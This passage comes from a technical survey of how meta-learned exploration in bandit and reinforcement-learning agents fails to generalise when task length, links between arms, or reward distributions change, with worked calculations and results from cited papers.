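*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports a similar advantage over Thompson sampling with three arms and gives the same explanation. But the agents still explored, and performed about as well, when the researchers gave no weight to rewards from later episodes. Their choices were random at first and became more predictable as they gathered experience. An agent can therefore appear to follow an exploration schedule without any reward for planning ahead, and training on longer tasks might not lengthen that schedule. Testing whether a schedule depends on task length requires training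 networks at several lengths and comparing them, as Lange and Sprekeler did.

### Expired schedules and misread inputs

Suppose an agent trains on 100-pull tasks and does worse than it should on 1,000-pull tasks. It may have learned to stop exploring as it nears pull 100. Near the end of a training task, the right choice was the arm that looked best so far, and the agent keeps choosing that arm for another 900 pulls, even if testing the other arms a few more times would now increase its total reward. Alternatively, the network may respond poorly to inputs it never received in training, such as a pull counter that reads 700 when it never passed 100 before, or a memory that holds far more history.

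Both problems also occur in language models. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) points out that training with a fixed limit rewards a model for stopping near that limit, and that a model that continues past it faces inputs unlike any it trained on. *e3* (2025) found that a short training budget suppresses exploration within an answer.

How the reward changes over time gives a first hint of whether an agent's schedule has expired or the agent is misreading its inputs. An agent whose schedule has expired keeps doing what it last settled on, so in a task that doesn't change, its reward per step should level off. A steady decline suggests misread inputs. An exception is an agent like the one in the grid world, which switches to an easy goal when time is short. It might switch at the end of its training length and never switch back. Its reward would also drop, but suddenly and at a predictable step.

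If the network receives a pull counter, a researcher can run the same 1,000-pull test in three ways:

1. *Leave the counter alone.* It runs up to 1,000, and most of its values are new to the network.
2. *Clamp it.* The counter stops at 100, a familiar value that used to mean the task was ending. If the agent does better than with the free-running counter, unfamiliar values were doing harm.
3. *Rescale it.* The counter advances by a tenth at each pull and reaches 100 only at the end. If this beats clamping, the agent's schedule was tied to the counter and had expired too early.

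If neither change helps, the failure has another cause, perhaps the agent's memory or a strategy that doesn't depend on elapsed time. For example, the short-trained agent in the noise-free bandit would never explore, whatever the counter showed. A counter shows how much of the task has passed, but not how long the task is. Agents can learn to use the length only if it varies in training.

Transformers need a different test. A transformer chooses each action based on a stored history, its context, so a longer task normally means a longer context. To separate the two, a researcher can lengthen the task but keep the context at its training length by dropping the oldest step whenever a new one is added. If the agent succeeds under this limit but fails when the context grows, the longer context is causing the failure. If it fails in both cases, context length cannot be the whole explanation.

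This test has confounds too. In training, the context may always have started with the agent's clumsy first attempts, but a rolling context soon drops them. The context's length can also affect how often the agent updates its behaviour. The transformer in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) was trained on windows of 20 steps, yet its average return was 0.519 with windows of 5 and 0.488 with windows of 20. Shorter windows allow more updates within a limited number of steps, so the higher return doesn't show that the network processes short windows better.

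### Agents past their training length

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest sign in a large agent that a learned exploration schedule can run out. DeepMind trained a transformer called AdA in a simulated 3D world where it had to discover hidden rules, such as which objects combine into something useful. AdA could attempt each task several times and keep its memory between attempts. It trained with one to six attempts per task, and in tests it kept improving up to 13 attempts but not beyond.

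The researchers then varied the number of training attempts and the length of the memory separately. Training with up to 24 attempts improved AdA's later attempts even when its memory stayed the same length. Extending the memory from 1,800 to 7,200 steps without more training attempts did not help. Doing both worked best. So a short memory can't fully explain why AdA stopped improving, and the researchers conclude that AdA learned better ways to explore and refine its solutions from longer training tasks. They ran each variant with only one random seed, having seen little variation between seeds.

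More recent results seem less like the effect of an expired schedule. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested transformer agents that search for a hidden goal while avoiding hidden hazards. In a dark room, where the agent sees only its own position, they compared training contexts of 300 and 1,500 steps, or about 10 and 50 episodes. In two robot tasks, they used training contexts of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes, and ran the frozen agents for 100 episodes. All the agents had a rolling context of 1,500 steps in the tests.

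| Task | Training context | Earlier return | Later return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 300 steps | 0.834 (episode 10) | 0.532 (episode 50) |
| Dark room | 1,500 steps | 0.751 (episode 10) | 0.980 (episode 50) |
| Point robot | 1,500 steps | 0.642 (episode 20) | 0.339 (episode 100) |
| Car robot | 1,500 steps | 0.911 (episode 20) | 0.045 (episode 100) |

In the dark room, the agent with the short training context was ahead at episode 10, as expected if it had learned to settle quickly. Its performance then declined, and by episode 50 its hazard penalty was four times as high as at episode 10. An agent that had only stopped searching would have kept to the route it had found, so misread inputs are the more likely cause of the decline.

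The robots' decline is harder to explain, because their context never exceeded its training length. By episode 50, the car robot had almost stopped reaching the goal and was hitting few hazards. The rolling context may by then have lost the episodes in which the robot first searched for the goal, but Kwon and colleagues did not test this. They placed goals and obstacles nearer the edges in the tests than in training, which made the tasks harder throughout but doesn't by itself explain a decline from one episode to the next.

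Doubling the task length had a smaller effect in *Tape* (2026), a benchmark built on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Agents trained on 32-step tasks and were tested on 64-step ones. Success fell by 4 to 6% with familiar rules and by about 15% with new ones. The paper reports a drop of 10 to 20%, which describes only the tests with new rules. The one meta-learned agent, PEARL-DQN, went from 7.4% to 7.0% with familiar rules and from 4.8% to 4.1% with new ones. Every agent failed more than nine times in ten even at the training length, so these results are little evidence of how a competent explorer would handle longer tasks.

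Some agents do keep working far past their training length. The transformer in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) learned to imitate a hand-written learning algorithm and continued to match it over long runs on 100 new tasks. At each update it receives a window of recent experience and the policy's current settings, and it returns new settings, so a longer run adds updates without lengthening the input. *IterResearch* (2025) trained a language agent on at most 32 rounds of research and ran it for up to 2,048. The paper attributes this to a working state that also doesn't grow with the task, but adds that the states the agent meets must stay similar to those in training.

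Transfer can also succeed when the context grows. Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *ReLIC*, trained a transformer to steer a simulated robot through unfamiliar houses in search of small objects. In each episode the robot started somewhere new in the same house and had up to 500 steps to find its target. The researchers trained the network with a context of 4,000 steps and tested it with 32,000, enough for about 80 episodes. Its success rate stayed above 50% after the first 20 episodes and passed 55% after 80. They tested a recurrent network of the kind Duan's group used on only twice its training context. Its success rate started at about 10% and fell with more episodes.

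The transformer may have succeeded partly because the researchers shuffled the older episodes in its context during training, which made it harder for the network to tie its behaviour to an episode's position. The task matters too, because the best strategy in each episode is to look for the target and remember what else turns up, and this hardly depends on how many episodes will follow. The robot had to use a history eight times longer than in training, but unlike an agent whose bandit task grows from 10 pulls to 100, it didn't need a different exploration schedule.

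## Changing how the options are related

In some tasks, the reward from one arm gives information about the others. An agent trained on such tasks learns to use this link to skip arms it would otherwise have had to try. In a task without the link, the agent may misread the rewards and skip the best arm, even when it has plenty of time to search.

### Two arms with linked payouts

In their 2016 experiments, Wang and colleagues used five sets of two-armed tasks. Each task lasted 100 pulls, and each pull paid 1 or 0. In the independent set, the program drew the two payout probabilities separately, each from anywhere between 0 and 1. In the other four sets, the probabilities added up to 1, so a win on one arm meant the same as a loss on the other. The uniform set allowed any such pair. The remaining three used a single pair and varied only which arm was better:

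| Set | Payout probabilities | One result multiplies the odds by | Most that learning can add to random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 | 40 |
| Medium | 0.75 and 0.25 | 3 | 25 |
| Hard | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 10 |

The researchers trained networks on each set and tested them on all five. On independent arms, networks trained on independent arms had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than the Gittins index. The other pairings gave four results:

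- On all four linked sets, networks trained on linked arms beat networks trained on independent arms.
- On independent arms, training on any of the linked sets hurt.
- Networks trained on easy or medium tasks did well on the uniform set. On hard tasks they matched the networks trained on hard tasks, or did marginally better.
- Networks trained on hard tasks did rather poorly on the other linked sets.

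The last result is surprising, because the best policy is the same for all four linked sets. The agent should give the left arm a point for each win on the left or loss on the right, give the right arm a point for each win on the right or loss on the left, and pull the arm with more points. The gap between the payouts doesn't matter. A network that had learned this rule perfectly from hard tasks would therefore also play optimally on easy ones.

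So the poor transfer must come from imperfect training. Wang and colleagues suggest this, citing the difficulty of the hard tasks. In 100 pulls of a hard task, always choosing the better arm earns only 10 more than choosing at random, while luck alone typically shifts the total by about 5. This gives the outer loop a weak signal to learn from.

How the researchers selected networks also affects how to read the results. They tried 100 settings of the training program and averaged the best five, which they picked using separate test episodes. Their description suggests that they picked a new five for each pairing of training and test set. If so, the good transfer came from networks chosen because they transferred well, and the harm on independent arms is more convincing because even the best five showed it.

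In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) repeated the whole comparison with a different outer-loop algorithm and reproduced the average performance. They also tested a network that treats all arms alike by design. It can't learn to favour an arm for its position, but it can still learn to assume that the payouts add up to 1. This network performed about as well as the ordinary one.

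A link of this kind helps less when there are more arms. *Learning to Learn* (Sung, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used bandits with two, four or six arms whose payout probabilities added up to 1. With six arms, a result on one gives information about the combined probability of the other five, but not about which of them is best. Unlike in the method from Wang's group, the agent's weights still change on each new task, guided by a second network trained on 1,000 earlier tasks. With two arms and 15 pulls, this agent reached an average reward of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for an agent that learned from scratch and 0.75 for always pulling the best arm. With six arms and 25 pulls, the figures were 0.32, 0.29 and 0.41. All the test tasks had the same link as the training tasks, so the experiment gives no evidence about what happens without it.

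### Getting stuck on the worse arm

The agent in the introductory example assumes that one arm pays with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, as in the medium set, but the left arm actually pays with probability 0.6 and the right arm with probability 0.9. The agent breaks ties at random. Suppose instead that it starts on the left arm and returns to it whenever the two are tied.

Let the score $S$ be the left arm's points minus the right arm's. The agent pulls left while $S\ge 0$ and right while $S<0$. Each left pull raises the score by one with probability 0.6 and lowers it by one with probability 0.4. The agent never tries the right arm unless the score reaches $-1$.

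Let $h$ be the probability that the score ever falls one below its present level. Either it falls at once, or it rises by one and later has to fall by two:

$$h=0.4+0.6\,h^2.$$

The solutions are $2/3$ and $1$. The smaller one applies because the score rises on average, so the agent never tries the better arm in a third of long tasks. The figure is already about 33.5% after 100 pulls, because an agent that leaves the left arm usually does so early.

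In the other two thirds, the agent reaches the right arm. There the score falls with probability 0.9 and rises with probability 0.1, and the same reasoning gives a probability of $1/9$ that it ever climbs back to zero. If it does, the agent is back where it started. The probability $L$ of ending up on the left arm for good therefore satisfies

$$L=\frac13+\frac23\cdot\frac19\,L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{9}{25}=36\%.$$

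With random tie-breaking, the failure rate on the new task was only about one in six. The agent's own way of breaking ties more than doubles that rate. The outer loop does not favor either way, because tie-breaking makes no difference to average reward on the training tasks.

When the agent gets stuck in a task, it loses 0.3 on every pull, or about 300 over 1,000 pulls. The average score hides this because, over many long tasks, the agent still earns 0.79 per pull, more than the 0.75 it would get by choosing at random.

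None of this can happen on the training tasks. If the left arm is the worse one, it gives a reward with probability 0.25, and each pull of it lowers the score by 0.5 on average, so the agent eventually has to switch. If the left arm is the better one and the agent switches to the right, its losses there raise the score again. Whichever arm the agent pulls, the evidence increasingly favours the better arm. On the new task, each pull of the left arm raises the score by 0.2 on average and each pull of the right arm lowers it by 0.8, so the evidence increasingly favours whichever arm the agent is pulling.

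The agent can stay on an arm only if the arm pays more than half the time. This divides the independent set into three groups:

- *One arm above a half and one below* (half of all tasks). The agent always ends up on the better arm, and its false assumption does no lasting harm.
- *Both arms above a half* (a quarter). The agent can get stuck on either.
- *Both arms below a half* (a quarter). The agent never settles. With payouts of 0.1 and 0.4, it goes on giving the worse arm 20% of its pulls however long the task lasts.

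One false assumption can make an agent stop exploring too soon or keep switching arms forever. A test for suffix failures would detect only the agent that stops. Wang and colleagues report average regret on independent arms, which combines results from all three groups of test tasks. If a trained network uses the point-counting rule, the lasting harm should appear only in the last two groups, so separating the test tasks by group would show whether the network uses it.

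Some evidence suggests that trained networks track which of their training tasks they are in. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, trained a network on two tasks of ten pulls each. In one task, the left arm always paid and the right arm never did; in the other, this was reversed. The network learned to try an arm at random and then stay with whichever arm paid, which earns 9.5 on average. The researchers also trained a network whose memory they wiped after every pull, but to which they gave the task's identity from the second pull on. It behaved the same way. They conclude that the first network's memory holds a belief about which task it is in. However, almost any successful agent would behave like this on such a simple task, so the comparison shows that such a belief would be enough to produce the behavior, not that the memory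 contains one.

With these two tasks, a network's mistakes can't always be predicted from its assumptions. If neither arm paid anything, a loss on each would rule out both tasks, and Bayes' rule would give no answer. The network would still choose an arm, but neither the theory nor the training determines which one. On the medium set, every sequence of wins and losses is possible in both kinds of task, so the ideal agent's response is always defined, even when it is badly wrong.

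### A fixed probe

With linked payouts, the agent can gain information without giving up immediate reward, because it can always pull the arm that looks best. Wang and colleagues also built a task in which the agent must give up immediate reward to gain information. It has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. Nine arms pay 1 and one, the target, pays 5. Arm 11 pays a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. The target changes from task to task, but arm 11 always identifies it.

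The pointer, arm 11, gives an average reward of 0.55, while a random pull of one of the other ten arms gives 1.4. An agent should therefore ignore the pointer if it has only one pull, but use it if it has two or more. The trained network learned to pull the pointer once and the target four times, for an average total reward of $0.55+4\times5=20.55$. Thompson sampling never pulls the pointer because the pointer can't be the best arm, so it had to search the other arms one by one even when given the true prior. UCB did even worse because it tries every arm once, even after it has found the target.

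A search without the pointer finds the target on each of the five pulls with probability one tenth, and half the time not at all. If it finds the target on pull $k$, it earns $k-1$ before that and 5 on each pull from then on. The average is

$$\frac{25+21+17+13+9}{10}+\frac12\times5=11.$$

Suppose the pointer always indicates a wrong arm. This is a hypothetical example, not an experiment that Wang and colleagues ran. An agent that keeps following the pointer pulls a wrong arm four times and gets 1 each time. A better strategy would be to try the indicated arm once and, after getting 1 instead of 5, search the other nine.

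| Strategy | Pointer correct | Pointer always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use the pointer and keep trusting it | 20.55 | 4.55 |
| Use the pointer, but search if the indicated arm pays 1 | 20.55 | 7.22 |
| Search without the pointer | 11 | 11 |

The agent that keeps following the pointer earns less than half of what it would have earned without the pointer. The first two strategies earn the same when the pointer is correct, so the outer loop does not favor the careful agent during training. By its second pull in the new task, the network has enough evidence to stop following the pointer, but training never required it to respond to such evidence.

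A pointer can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. If it is right in a fraction $r$ of tasks, trusting it earns $4.55+16r$, which beats plain search when $r$ is above about 40%. An agent that trusts a somewhat unreliable pointer may therefore be making a reasonable choice, and a test has to include enough wrong pointers to distinguish that choice from blind trust.

Moving the pointer can do similar damage. Suppose arm 3 becomes the pointer and arm 11 becomes an ordinary arm. The agent still pulls arm 11 first and usually gets a reward of 1. In training, that reward meant the target was arm 10, so an agent that keeps the old rule spends its other four pulls there. In eight tasks out of ten it earns a total of 5, even though pulling arm 3 would have revealed the target.

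Another of Wang and colleagues' tasks depends on a fixed link between actions and places. In each round, one action led to place A with probability 0.75 and otherwise to place B, and the other action did the reverse. One place gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and versions of the task differed only in which place was better. The network learned to use the link. If it got a reward after an action had led to the less likely place, it tended to switch to the action that usually led there.

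Suppose the two actions swapped effects. An agent certain of the old link would still learn which place was better, but would keep choosing the action that usually led to the other one. It would earn 0.3 per round, compared with 0.7 in training and 0.5 for choosing at random. More rounds wouldn't help, because the agent already knows which place is better and is wrong only about how to reach it.

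### Later experiments with informative actions

Later work has confirmed that networks can learn to use informative actions, including ones that are noisy or come in chains. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) trained transformers to identify the best arm with 90% confidence in as few pulls as possible. In some of the bandits, the average reward of a "magic" arm encodes which arm is best. The noisier the magic arm was, the less noisy the others were, so the agent had to balance the two sources of information. It came close to the theoretical minimum number of pulls at every noise level. It also learned to follow chains in which each magic arm points to the next. In another task, where each guess reveals whether the answer is higher or lower, it found the correct option out of 256 in at most eight guesses.

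These agents kept their accuracy and speed when the researchers moderately changed the distribution of ordinary bandits. The reported tests on changed tasks did not include a magic arm, so they don't show what the agent does when such an arm misleads it. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* uses a similar bandit but states the rule in the prompt, including which arm is informative. Its agent therefore has to apply a link it has been told about rather than drop one it has learned.

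Kirsch and colleagues come closest to testing a change in which action is informative. They trained networks on standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then shuffled the order of the inputs and actions. The ordinary recurrent network failed, but the network that treats all inputs and actions alike adapted to the new order and did as well as before.

In a small grid world, the researchers also swapped the rewards of two objects, a heart worth 1 and a trap worth −1. The ordinary network kept collecting hearts and lost reward each time. The symmetric network learned which object to collect, but it had to learn this even when the rewards were unchanged. In that case it started with close to zero reward, while the ordinary network collected hearts from the beginning. Each result comes from three training runs.

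An informative action can also become pointless without becoming misleading. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes giving the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When given a sum without unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often still asked for the value of one of the numbers first. The habit came from the prompt, not an outer loop, and its only effect was an unnecessary question.

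Shah and colleagues also report a much more harmful case, in which the source of information was false. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from task to task. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present but could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order, so it did not have to search for the order itself.

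In the tests, the researchers replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although it received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have detected the mistake. Over 100 random seeds, it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and received fewer penalties than when it competently followed the bad partner.

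*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this agent, reports that the agent also repeats an incorrect path learned from a false guide, even after the guide has left. The paper hypothesizes that training with a variety of guides, including unreliable ones, could help.

Shah and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing the wrong goal, following its partner. They define a goal by behaviour alone, so the network need not represent one. The same behaviour would come from an agent that pursues reward but assumes that partners know the way, much as the agent in the eleven-armed task might assume that its pointer is reliable. The network was also trained to predict where its partner was, which may have made following easier to learn than searching.

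## Changing how rewards are distributed

Suppose an agent trains on bandits with ten arms, nine of which always give a reward of 1 and one of which always gives 5. Only the position of the good arm varies between tasks, and each task lasts 20 pulls. The agent should try a new arm on each pull until it finds the 5, then keep pulling that arm. On average, it finds the 5 on pull 5.5 and collects a total reward of 82.

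At least two rules lead to this behaviour. The agent could search until an arm gives a reward of at least 5, or until an arm gives a reward above 1. In the training tasks both rules lead to the same pulls, so the outer loop cannot favour either.

If the best arm pays 3 instead of 5, an agent using the above-1 rule stays on that arm once it finds it and earns about 51. An agent using the wait-for-5 rule tries all ten arms without finding a 5. If it then keeps cycling through them, it earns 12 per round, or 24 in total. This agent explores for too long, since it finds the best arm within ten pulls but doesn't stay on it. Returning to that arm after one full round would have earned 42, but the agent never had to do this in training, because every search there succeeded within ten pulls.

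Bayes' rule can't predict how a network will respond to a reward of 3, because that reward had zero probability in every training task. If the network receives rewards as plain numbers, then at some value between 1 and 5 it has to switch from moving on to staying, and training doesn't determine that value. In their eleven-armed task, Wang and colleagues instead gave each possible reward its own on-off input. A reward of 3 would then turn on an input that had been off throughout training. The weights on that input would still be close to their random starting values, so two networks that behaved identically in training could respond differently.

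Neither rule is better in general. The table adds a comparison rule, under which the agent stays with an arm once it has paid more than some other arm the agent has tried. It gives the average total reward over 20 pulls:

| Task | Wait-for-5 rule | Above-1 rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 82 | 82 | 81.6 |
| Best arm pays 3 | 24 | 51 | 50.8 |
| One of the nine other arms pays 2 | 82.5 | 63.3 | 63.5 |
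| All rewards halved | 14 | 41 | 40.8 |
| All rewards doubled | 164 | 56 | 163.2 |

When one of the other arms gives 2, the above-1 rule makes the agent stop too soon half the time, because it finds the 2 before the 5 and stays there. Halving or doubling all rewards doesn't change which arm is best or how to find it, but the wait-for-5 rule fails when rewards are halved, and the above-1 rule fails when they are doubled. Only the comparison rule works in both cases. However, it gets slightly less reward in training, because when the first arm gives 5, the agent still has to try another arm to learn that 5 is good. The outer loop therefore slightly favours rules tied to the exact amounts.

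### Noisier rewards

Rewards can also become noisier while keeping the same averages. An agent trained on reliable rewards may then settle on the wrong arm after one lucky result. The number of pulls needed to tell two arms apart is proportional to the rewards' variance, so if the variance rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent needs nine times as many pulls.

Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, tested changes in reward variance on three-armed bandits. They used decision-pretrained transformers, which learn to predict the best arm from recorded histories instead of learning from their own rewards. One training set had a variance of 0.1 and histories that strongly favoured the best arm. They then tested the transformers on 1,000 new bandits at each of several higher variances, including 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Regret rose with the noise. Noise makes a bandit harder for any learner, so this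 rise alone doesn't show a failure to transfer. But transformers trained on more varied noise and less biased histories performed better.

The two training sets differed in both noise and bias, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The bias alone could do a lot of harm. Under the recording rule that Yang and Chen describe, about 87% of the pulls in the biased histories went to the best arm, compared with 47% in the others. A transformer could therefore predict the best arm by selecting the one pulled most often, regardless of the rewards. In a test, the history consists of the transformer's own choices, so this shortcut would make it keep choosing whichever arm it picked early on.

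Yang and Chen also added a training bonus for choosing arms whose average reward a second network predicted poorly. With this bonus, regret rose less steeply as noise increased, but the advantage shrank at higher noise levels.

In earlier tests, *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a transformer of this kind handled changes in reward noise about as well as Thompson sampling, and still worked after a switch from continuous to win-or-lose rewards. So more noise doesn't always break a learned strategy, and the harm probably depends on how varied the training histories were.

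### Searching where the reward used to be

An agent can also learn where rewards tend to be and search only there. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested three methods on tasks outside their training range:

- *MAML* learns a set of starting weights and then updates them by gradient steps on each new task.
- *RL²* is the recurrent network of Duan's group, whose weights stay fixed.
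- *VariBAD* also keeps its weights fixed. One part of it learns to predict the environment from the agent's experience, and passes the resulting belief about the task to the part that chooses actions.

In the navigation task, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a hidden goal on its edge. The researchers trained each agent with goals on one side of the circle (left, right, top or bottom) and tested it with goals on another. In the ordinary version, the reward at every step is the negative of the distance to the goal. In the sparse version, the reward is zero unless the agent is close to the goal.

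The other tasks used simulated robots. A two-legged "cheetah" trained to run at speeds in one range. It then had to run either at speeds in another range or as far as possible in one direction. In the hardest test, agents switched between the cheetah and a four-legged "ant", which has a different body and controls.

Xiong and colleagues scored each agent on a scale where 0 is the performance of an untrained network and 1 that of a network trained from scratch on the new task. They also tested RL² and VariBAD with gradient updates to all their weights on the new task. The scores below are averages over all pairings of different training and test ranges, with three training runs each:

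| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah, new speeds | Cheetah, speed to direction | Between cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

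The agents with fixed weights had only a few episodes in each new task, while the networks trained from scratch had between 2 and 10 million steps. Having less experience may explain some of the gap, but it can't explain why both agents did worse than an untrained network in ordinary navigation.

A rough calculation suggests that RL² did little better there than an agent that ignores its rewards and goes where the goals used to be. If the circle has radius 1 and an untrained network stays near the centre, the network is always about 1 away from the goal. An agent that walks to the middle of its old goal region ends up about 1.6 away on average, which gives a score of about −0.6, compared with −0.49 for RL². The reward at every step indicated how far away the goal was, so RL² had the information it needed, but it had not learned to use that information for goals outside the old region.

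In sparse navigation, the agent gets no such information until it comes close to the goal. This is why MAML fell from 0.80 to 0.00. Its updates follow a policy gradient, which in its simplest form is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the agent's position and $G_t$ the total reward from step $t$ on. Actions that led to more reward become more likely. If the agent never finds any reward, every $G_t$ is zero and the weights don't change. Xiong and colleagues found that MAML searched only a small area in the direction of its training goals, and that its gradients stayed at zero throughout. So a method that can in principle adapt to any task learned nothing, because its exploration never reached a reward.

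The researchers also plotted the paths of a VariBAD agent that had trained with goals on the left and now had to find goals on the right. With fixed weights, it followed the same path to the left in every episode. Once the researchers began updating its weights, it wandered in various directions and sometimes reached the right side. Xiong and colleagues attribute the wandering to parts of the agent that could still learn when every reward was zero, such as the part that predicts the environment. Changes in these parts also changed the agent's actions. The researchers describe the resulting exploration as quite random, and it did not reliably lead the agent to the goal.

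Updating the weights worked better when the researchers continued training on many tasks from the new region instead of one. In sparse navigation, RL² then scored 0.71, VariBAD 0.79 and MAML −0.02, relative to networks meta-trained from scratch on that region. In most of the ordinary navigation tests, though, RL² and VariBAD took longer to reach their best performance than a network trained from scratch. VariBAD's performance also sometimes dipped when the researchers updated its weights on familiar tasks.

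An agent that recognised an unfamiliar task could search more widely, but recurrent agents may be too confident in their best guess about the task to do so. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) treats a recurrent agent's memory as this best guess and estimates how wide a range of other guesses is plausible. The range was narrow even while the best guess kept changing as data came in. The researchers computed the range from outside the network, using an approximation that they say doesn't fit the network perfectly, so the result suggests overconfidence but doesn't show that overconfidence stops agents from searching more widely.

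### Other reasons for a narrow search

Poor results on a wider range of goals can also come from unstable training. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) trained MAML on a similar navigation task with goals in a square around the starting point. They changed only the size of the square, then tested the agents on goals up to 2 units away in each direction.

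| Training goals within | Training runs that converged |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.5 (the standard setting) | 5 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 2 of 5 |
| 2.0 (the whole test range) | 1 of 5 |

Agents trained on the standard square generalised reasonably well, but even agents trained on the whole test range performed badly on it. Those agents faced no unfamiliar goals, so the outer loop must have caused their poor performance. Mehta and colleagues kept the original experiment's training settings, which may have suited the standard square best.

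An agent may also repeat a search because it can't remember where it has already looked. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) compared agents in mazes where only the goal gives a reward, plotting the paths of several agents in episodes 1, 2, 5 and 10 of the same task. An earlier transformer, ECET, tended to take similar paths each time, which the researchers attribute to its short memory within an episode. Their own agent also stores a summary of each past episode, and it explored new areas and repeated itself less. The plots cover a single task, but they show that a repeated path needn't reflect a belief about where goals lie. To distinguish the two causes, a researcher could train agents with goals spread over the whole maze. The repetition should then disappear if it came from a learned preference for one region, but persist if it came from poor memory.

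More varied rewards in training help when the outer loop can handle them. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-by-nine grid in which every cell has its own reward and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. The researchers varied the numbers of grid layouts and reward patterns in training, then gave each agent six episodes on a new task. A variant of RL² improved on new tasks as either number grew, but matched its training performance only after training on many of both. The researchers explain that meta-learning encourages an agent to learn a narrow prior over rewards.

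They compared it with a behaviour foundation model, which trains without any rewards. It learns a set of features $\phi(s)$ for each state $s$, and a policy for every possible weighting $z$ of those features. In a new task, it finds the weighting for which $\phi(s)^\top z$ best fits the rewards observed so far, and follows the matching policy. Because it has no prior over rewards to unlearn, it adapted to new reward patterns in a fixed grid. But its performance only just levelled off by the end of the six episodes, and it failed when training covered more than one layout. Grigsby and colleagues report that a hybrid of the two methods can match meta-learning on the training rewards and also adapt to others.

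### Rewards that change during a task

In all these tasks, the rewards stay the same from the first step to the last. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities, which always added up to 1, changed during the task. The probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the network could infer which only from its rewards.

A standard model of this kind of learning is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which updates the estimated value $v$ of an arm after each reward $r$:

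$$v\leftarrow v+\alpha\,(r-v).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how quickly old rewards lose their influence. Rewards from before the last four pulls of the arm make up about 6% of the estimate with $\alpha=0.5$ and about 66% with $\alpha=0.1$. Higher rates suit payouts that change faster.

The network had less regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best fixed learning rate, 0.5. To see whether the network adjusted its own learning rate, Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices in blocks of ten episodes of the same kind. The fitted rate was higher in episodes where payouts changed quickly. When they fitted the same models to the fixed-rate learner, they recovered its rate in both kinds of episode, so the fitting method alone had not produced the difference. The fit to the network improved when they allowed for some choices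 that the estimated values couldn't explain, so the rule didn't describe the network exactly.

The network could adjust because its training included both slow and fast changes. The experiment does not show that it would adjust to a speed outside that range, or to a kind of change that was not in its training. For example, if the left arm got worse while the right arm stayed the same, the network might switch to the right arm even though it had not improved, because in training a worse left arm always meant a better right arm.

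The point-counting agent from the tasks with payouts of 0.75 and 0.25 shows what can happen without training on change. On average, the better arm's lead grows by half a point per pull, so after 50 pulls it is about 25 points ahead. If the payouts then swap, the lead shrinks at the same rate, and the agent needs about 50 more pulls to switch arms. In a 100-pull task, it spends nearly all of the second half on the worse arm and earns about as much overall as it would by choosing at random. If the swap comes at pull 500 of 1,000, the recovery takes about 500 pulls.

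An ideal agent whose training tasks had a 2% chance of a swap before each pull could never start a pull more than 98% sure which arm was better, so its odds could never exceed 49 to 1. Each loss divides the odds by three, and the possibility of another swap moves them further towards even. Four losses in a row are therefore always enough to make it switch, however long the arm has been doing well. In a task without swaps, however, it sometimes leaves the better arm after a run of bad luck.

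Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt to changing tasks with fixed weights, describe the general problem as one of stale evidence. In a fixed task, a longer history gives the agent more information, but after a change, part of that history supports the wrong choice. They argue that success on new tasks doesn't show that an agent can recover from a change within a task. One of the measures they recommend is dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the arm that is best at each moment:

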